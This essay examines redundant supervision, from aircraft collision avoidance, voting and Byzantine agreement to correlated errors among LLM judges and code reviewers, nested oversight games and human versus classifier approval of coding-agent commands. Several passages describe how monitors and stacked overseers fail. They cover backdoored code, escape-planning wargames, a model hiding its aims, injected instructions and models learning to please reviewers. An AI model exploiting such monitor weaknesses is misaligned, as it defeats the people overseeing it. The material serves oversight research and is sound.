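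The two units can run different software. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), introduces a newer system, ACAS X, that is fully interoperable with TCAS.

This exchange narrowly meets the four conditions for control. Each unit decides from its own measurements, A's message restricts what B's unit may choose, and no person picks the directions. B's unit must comply, except in some cases where A's choice would make the aircraft cross each other's altitude. A's unit therefore works like a gate that blocks one option. It has this power because it sent the first message, and loses it when the encounter ends, so neither unit outranks the other.

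The units control each other's choices, but pilots fly the aircraft and may act against a unit's directions, as one crew did before the Überlingen collision in 2002. Each unit also relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports, so a faulty altimeter could lead both units to agree on the wrong directions.

### Voting

When two computers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Knowing that there is an error may be enough if stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs give different results.

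A system that can't stop needs an answer. In triple redundancy, three computers do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result. No computer is in charge, but any two can overrule the third. If each gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If three computers vote and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when each computer is wrong more than half the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

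### Why three members cannot tolerate one traitor

The calculation assumes that everyone counts the same votes. But a faulty computer, or an AI agent under an attacker's control, might send "yes" to one member and "no" to another. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that three processors can't tolerate a faulty one among them if it sends inconsistent messages, although engineers had generally assumed that they could.

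Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), explain the result with generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure with two properties:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

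Suppose there are only two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 is loyal and receives the order "attack", but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander ordered a retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and is lying about the order. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is a traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, whatever lieutenant 1 reports. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, and no procedure can prevent this.

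A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true copies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

In general, tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 members, so ten agents can tolerate three traitors but not four. If 3*f* members were enough, three generals could each play the part of *f* members and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. With digital signatures, nobody can misreport a signed order, and Pease and colleagues found that 2*f* + 1 members are then enough.

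These results guarantee agreement among the loyal members if there are no more than *f* traitors. But if ten agents run on the same model, an injected instruction that deceives one may deceive all ten.

### Separately written programs fail together

Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so voting among them can't correct those bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version from the same specification, and the system votes among the outputs. The benefit depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

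Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote their programs separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the others all passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed.

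Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. After some of its supporters attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams work would probably not help much.

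Butler and Finelli also point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software has to be extremely reliable, it is impractical to prove by testing that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independent failures would coincide only once in a trillion runs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, while 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs written by different agents or in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

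Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 contains all three.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Part of this drop came from one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all the single-program failures and which two better programs could outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two members failed on the same tests.

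In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

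### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of bad actions. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two checkers that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

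| Correlation | Both miss | Chance that one checker misses an action the other has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes the pair let through more than five times as many bad actions as an independent pair would.

Adding more checkers of the same kind may barely help. For example, checkers have a correlation of 0.5 if they all give the same verdict on a random half of the actions and judge the other half independently. They then all miss the same 10% of the shared half, which is 5% of the total. A third checker lowers the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

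The formula can also estimate correlation from published miss rates. In Chenglin Yang's tests of gates for coding agents, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The correlation between written rules and one judge was about zero.

### Language models that judge each other

A model judging another model's answer may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes were, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Nine models then judged other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing an answer key.

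Goel and colleagues found that every judge model tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after they allowed for the scored models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

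Researchers had already found that models favour their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. Using another model as the judge stops a model from favouring its own answers, but the results from Goel and colleagues suggest that a judge similar to that model may have much the same bias.

A model that is bad at finding its own errors doesn't necessarily favour itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical solutions, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so those errors may have been subtle.

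More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, random picks among them would match 33% of the time. These results come mostly from multiple-choice tests of older models, so they don't show how correlated the errors are between the reviewers companies use today.

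*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 248,641 code changes that AI agents had both written and reviewed. About 82% had no detected review from a different AI product. Three of the four reviewers that the study compared wrote 58–65% more comments per change on code from their own product, and the fourth showed almost no difference. This doesn't suggest that reviewers were lenient towards their own product's code, since leniency might lead to fewer comments.

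This is only weak evidence against self-preference. Most of the gap came from a few changes with many comments, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not match the changes by size or language. Two products may also use the same model, and nobody knows how many bugs the code contained. The researchers propose planting known bugs in code and comparing reviewers that run on the same, related and independent models.

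### Making the checkers less alike

The most obvious remedy is to use models from different families. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a family as related models of different sizes, so a larger version of the same model doesn't count as a different family. The programming experiments partly support this remedy. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request, but programs from different models still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

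Using judges of different designs may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and a second decision model from another company showed a similar pattern. The written rules in Yang's tests probably made more independent errors because such rules match fixed patterns and don't interpret what an action means.

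Giving the checkers different information can also help. A reviewer that reads an agent's explanation of its code can adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions. Withholding the explanation, as Anthropic does with its classifier for Claude Code, prevents this. But there is little research on how much such separation helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that earlier work hadn't compared reviewers in the same conversation with those that start a new conversation or use another model.

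A checker can also do a different task from the system it checks. In the interceptor program, a second program that measured the circle through the three points would repeat the error, but one that looked for any smaller circle containing the points would expose it. For claims in ordinary language, a checker can ask a model about both a statement and its opposite. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes. The checker doesn't need to know the right answer, but it can't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

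Choosing a second checker for its independence may let more bad actions through if that checker is much weaker. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of bad actions. Adding an equally good one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's leaves 5.5% undetected. Adding an independent checker that misses 40% is better, since it leaves only 4%, but one that misses 70% leaves 7%. The break-even point is a 55% miss rate. If the independent checker that misses 40% replaces the first instead of joining it, four times as many bad actions get through as with the first alone.

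A weak checker may also fail on the cases where the developer needs it most. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three models at checking solutions, and it could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

When either of two checkers can stop an action, adding a weak one can cause more false alarms. If the first wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and the second 10%, together they block nearly 11%, assuming their false alarms are independent.

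## Several supervisors in one network

Combining supervisors can cause failures that none of them would cause alone. The failures depend on how the supervisors are connected. Supervisors may form a chain in which one watches the next, or they may work side by side on the same system. Several systems may also react to one another in a loop.

### Who supervises the supervisor

A classifier that checks a coding agent can make mistakes too. Another system could check the classifier, but that system would also need checking. Each added level may catch some of the errors below it, but the top level always goes unchecked.

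Designers can end this regress by putting a part at the top that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly before it runs. Examples include the decision module that compares a car's stopping distance with the gap ahead, and the counter that interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row. Such a part needs less watching while it runs, but it can enforce only simple rules.

They can also put a person at the top. People can judge cases that nobody foresaw, but they can't follow everything that thousands of agents do.

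A third option is a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises. Developers may have more reason to trust an older, less capable model, because they have tested it for longer and it is less able to deceive them. But the stronger system may outwit it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, the hazard analysis of a planned test flight, describes a neural network supervised by two automatic systems and a person. The network flies an aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. A safety filter adjusts any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. A separate envelope monitor tracks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and switches control to a safety pilot if one exceeds its limit. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

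The filter and the monitor enforce different limits, so they can interfere with each other. If the filter commanded a turn sharp enough to exceed the monitor's limits, the monitor would disconnect it while it was avoiding a collision. The analysis therefore requires the filter to stay within the monitor's limits.

### Nested oversight

A weak supervisor is more likely to succeed when the system it oversees is only slightly stronger. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model.

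Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
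- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company plans its escape, a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates what happens.

From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

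*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved as models became more generally capable, while Houdinis stayed about the same. In Mafia, both improved, but Guards improved faster. Houdinis improved faster only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

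Every step of nested oversight has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the formula gives:

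| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better here than either one or four. If the game favours neither side, nesting lowers the success rate from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the ratings from their games. For a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses at random in Debate is right half the time, which makes that result less impressive. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

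The models played only single rounds, so the figures for several steps are calculations. They assume that the steps are independent and that a model which loses to its Guard can be trusted as the next Guard. A model that hid its aims in one round would break both assumptions.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and people could often see the backdoors at a glance. In Debate, the two debaters never worked together to deceive the judge. The models are now old. The results are therefore better evidence that a wider gap makes oversight harder than they are of how likely oversight is to succeed.

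Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each generation has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of the first seven succeed is 48%.

### Two correctors for one error

Supervisors that work side by side can fail even when each works well alone. Suppose an online shop needs 100 more copies of its checkout program, and one corrector overcorrects, removing 1.2 times the error. It starts 120 copies, 20 too many, and then removes 24, which leaves the shop 4 short. Each new error is −0.2 times the last, so the error soon shrinks to almost nothing.

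Now suppose the shop has two such correctors, and each responds to the whole error. Together they start 240 copies, which is 140 too many. They then remove 336, which leaves the shop 196 short. Each round leaves −1.4 times the previous error:

| Round | Shortage with one corrector | Shortage with two correctors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −140 |
| 2 | 4 | 196 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −274 |

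*n* correctors that each remove *k* times the error act like a single corrector that removes *nk* times the error, so *nk* has to stay below 2 even with up-to-date readings. Three correctors that each remove 0.7 times the error would also fail, because together they remove 2.1 times the error, and testing each one separately would not reveal this.

Halving each correction would solve the problem, but the designer of each corrector would have to know about the other corrector. The correctors could also take turns, each with a fresh reading. The first would then leave −20, and the second would bring that to 4. Or one corrector could have priority, with the other standing by while it acts.

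### The Überlingen collision

Conflicting orders from a machine and a human controller contributed to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes. Both had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system whose units agree on opposite directions. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

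| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

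All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either supervisor could have prevented the collision alone. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS advice. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

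TCAS received nothing from the controller, and the controller's screen did not show TCAS advice, so neither supervisor received the other's orders. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the report because another aircraft was calling at the same moment. The controller was working alone at two screens, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger and tried three times to call.

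TCAS could not prevent the collision by reversing its advice. According to the BFU, a modification that engineers had already developed would have told the Boeing to climb instead, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. TCAS version 7.1, released in 2008, allows more such reversals.

The two crews had different instructions for such a conflict. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that the Tupolev's manual put the controller's orders first, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS. ICAO's training guidance had favoured TCAS since 1997. But FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, points out that ICAO's standards also let pilots use their own judgement, so neither crew broke them.

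A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then advised its crew to climb, but they kept descending. A DC-10 was also descending towards the same point, on the advice of its own TCAS. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the aircraft carried 677 people and only chance prevented a collision.

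ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. The current version in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow TCAS advice even if a controller orders something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advice. Once a pilot reports the advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

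Giving TCAS priority in the last seconds makes sense because it measures the other aircraft's position about once a second, while the radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds. It also coordinates both aircraft, while the controller had given an order to only one. The BFU adds that TCAS advises pilots to climb or descend only when other means of separation have failed, and that checking with the controller could use up the remaining time.

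The priority rule doesn't make either supervisor more accurate. If a faulty altimeter leads TCAS to give bad advice, the controller can't overrule it. But following one imperfect supervisor may be much safer than having each crew follow a different one.

### The flash crash

Machines can also form a loop in which each reacts to the effects of the others. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the crash to a large sale of E-Mini contracts, S&P 500 share index futures that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

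A mutual fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep the contracts.

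A simplified calculation shows how such a circle can make the program's sales grow. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in the next minute, and there is no other trading. Each minute, the program then sells 0.09*m* times as many contracts as it did the minute before. Its sales shrink by 10% a minute if *m* is 10 and grow by 8% a minute if *m* is 12.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard on the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because the next trades could have moved the price too far. During the pause, the programs had no new trades to react to. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

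The pause didn't correct the fund's program, which went on selling for several minutes as the price recovered. The pause also applied only to the E-Mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The regulators concluded that automated selling of a large order can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially when the selling program ignores price. They also warned that high trading volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. They said a pause can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. The recovery supports this, although we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause.

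The trading programs were not supervising one another, because none of them enforced a rule on another. The safeguard was closer to a very simple supervisor, like a fixed spending limit. It applied its limit to the whole market, so it worked without identifying a faulty program. Supervisors that checked each program against its own instructions might have found nothing wrong, since the fund's program was selling at the rate its users had set.

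### Finding the conflicts in advance

At Überlingen, both TCAS units worked as designed, so testing them for faults would not have revealed the danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such dangers in the connections between parts. Its developers include Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment with Knight on separately written programs. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

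1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. Draw the control loops, showing which part commands which and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be missing, wrong for the situation, too early or late, or too long or short.
4. Work out how each of these failures could happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

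The analysis of the neural-network aircraft applies this method to each connection in the chain. One connection runs from the safety filter to the control selector, a switch that sends either the filter's commands or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. The analysis includes these possible failures:

| Failure | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The connection between the filter and the selector drops out | The selector alerts the pilot and switches to the pilot's commands |
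| Wrong command | The filter sends a speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | The filter uses the units that the selector expects |
| Late command | The filter's calculation takes longer than one control cycle | The filter must finish within part of the cycle |

A speed of 400 knots is about 675 feet per second. If the selector read 675 as knots, it would command a speed nearly 70% too high, even if both parts had passed their own tests. The analysis lists no failure of duration for this command, but the filter could take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace if it held a turn too long after avoiding a collision.

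The analysis also finds failures that involve more than one supervisor. The filter has no information about the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it could avoid a collision by steering into that turbulence. The safety pilot has to watch for this. The envelope monitor could also hand control to the pilot while its display still shows the neural network flying, so the pilot might not realise that nobody is controlling the aircraft.

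A control diagram can also expose conflicts of authority. According to the analysis, two controllers on the same level may have no agreed way to settle contradictory commands. A diagram of the rules in force in 2002 would have shown the Tupolev's air traffic controller and its TCAS unit as two such controllers.

STPA can't estimate how likely a failure is, and it covers only the connections that analysts think to draw. The aircraft analysis lists requirements for a flight that had not yet taken place, so it isn't evidence that meeting them prevents accidents. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including one that sets insulin doses, and found that the main steps of STPA carried over but needed adapting to systems that are hard to interpret.

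Networks of AI agents are even harder to analyze. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to look for ways people could lose control of AI. They note that a system can be dangerous even when every part behaves as intended. However, their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or no single controller.

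### Agreement and permission

Several agents may agree on an action that none of them has permission to take. Suppose five pricing agents at a shop all conclude that a product's price should fall by 40%, but the owner allows cuts of at most 20%. Their agreement may be evidence that the cut would increase sales, though weak evidence if they run on the same model and share its errors. The owner's limit still applies. If a unanimous vote could override it, an attacker who misled all five agents could set any price.

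Letting a separate authority decide what is permitted avoids this. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes such a separation in AAM/5C, a design for large companies' computer systems. Agents can reach a consensus, but every action still needs explicit authorisation. An orchestration layer proposes the action, a governance layer decides whether policy permits it, and a security layer issues the authorisation. A checkpoint then verifies the authorisation before the action goes ahead. In the pricing example, the governance layer would refuse the cut however many agents supported it.

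The design guarantees that every action passing a checkpoint carries a verified authorisation. As with other gates, every route to an action must have a checkpoint. The keys that protect authorisations must also be secure, and the system must carry out exactly the action that the checkpoint verified.

A separate authority also raises the question of who supervises it. In Goujon's design, the governance layer applies fixed policies rather than a language model's judgement, which makes the layer easier to verify, but people still have to write those policies. The design is conceptual, and its performance figures, such as reaching consensus within half a second in 95% of cases, are untested targets.

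## How machine supervision differs from a human in the loop

Until recently, the programmer using a coding agent usually supervised it by approving or refusing each risky command. Reviewing models can now make nearly all of these decisions, but people still have work to do before, during and after the agent's run, and someone must still be accountable for the result.

### In, on and over the loop

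*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common set of definitions. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance, without following individual decisions.

A programmer who answers permission prompts is in the loop. The safety pilot in the planned neural-network flight is on the loop, because the aircraft flies itself unless the pilot takes over. An administrator is over the loop when they write a company's rules for its coding agents and read a monthly report on what the rules blocked.

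Not everyone uses the terms this way. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists apply "in the loop" both to people who label training examples and to managers who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the system waits, and on the loop if it goes ahead. A prompt that waits for approval puts a programmer in the loop, while one that proceeds unless the programmer objects within 30 seconds puts the programmer on it, even if the two prompts look almost identical.

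Baum and Laux have no separate category for people over the loop, but count them as on the loop in an "anticipatory" way because these people constrain the system before it acts. One person can also have several roles. In their example, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

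Almost all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move people onto the loop later. One wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

### Speed and volume

Some decisions come too fast for a person to check. The decision module that keeps a car from hitting a wall, for example, runs ten times a second. A model that reviews an agent's commands is much slower, but it can check each one while the agent waits, at any time of day.

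Even when there is time for a person to decide, there may be too many decisions. At 20 seconds each, the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take a programmer four hours. With Auto-review, at most three reached a person, who could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

Most programmers won't spend four hours reading approval prompts, so they read them less carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving each decision as the strongest form of human control, but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises.

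### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its auto mode classifier. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands:

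| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, when about 16 would be expected if the two made mistakes independently. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person who glances at every prompt would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 the classifier stopped alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

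Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly would reach the fiftieth sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

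Anthropic then looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model score how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

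In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they are willing to object when a request gets their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and in those sessions the alternative to a classifier may be no check at all.

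### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product while preparing to make it the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

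To match the classifier, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for routine prompts late in a long session, but more plausible for a single important change that a programmer expects and sets aside time to check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The study also measured catch rates but not false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which suggests that it didn't get its high score by refusing nearly everything. There is no comparable figure for the testers.

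The field comparison is weaker because it covers only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 60 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

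If the grader is a model that misses the same dangers as the classifier, it will undercount the harm in auto mode. The classifier has already stopped many of the dangers that both can detect, so a larger share of those left are ones the grader also misses.

### Context, independence and authority

The study also gave people little chance to use their knowledge of their own project, which is usually what they know best. A programmer who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows whether that includes a colleague's. The classifier has to infer this, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in March happened because it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

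But a person who knows what they want may still not know what the agent is doing. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its tools, its earlier actions and the current state of the work. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewing model can read a much longer record than a person can, if its developer provides one.

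A person should also be a more independent check than a second copy of the agent's model, but less so if they see the machine's answer first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number.

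People using a coding agent also want it to finish. This gives them a reason to approve that a separate reviewer doesn't have.

A human's clearer advantage is authority. A project's owner can decide that losing some files is an acceptable risk, or change the rules for next time, while a classifier can only estimate what the owner would permit. Even an excellent classifier can't grant permission that the owner never gave, which is a reason to send it fewer unclear cases.

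### The case for repairing human oversight

Mitchell and colleagues think that developers should repair human oversight and give overseers' needs as much importance as agents' abilities. They begin with an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

Overseeing AI agents can make people worse at oversight, an effect Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Within a session, repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, and people stop reading what they approve. Over longer periods, programmers who rarely write or debug code may lose the skills they need to judge it.

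Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often train and evaluate models on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward confident plans that are easy to skim, which then make users even less careful. A coding model can learn to satisfy an automated reviewer in the same way.
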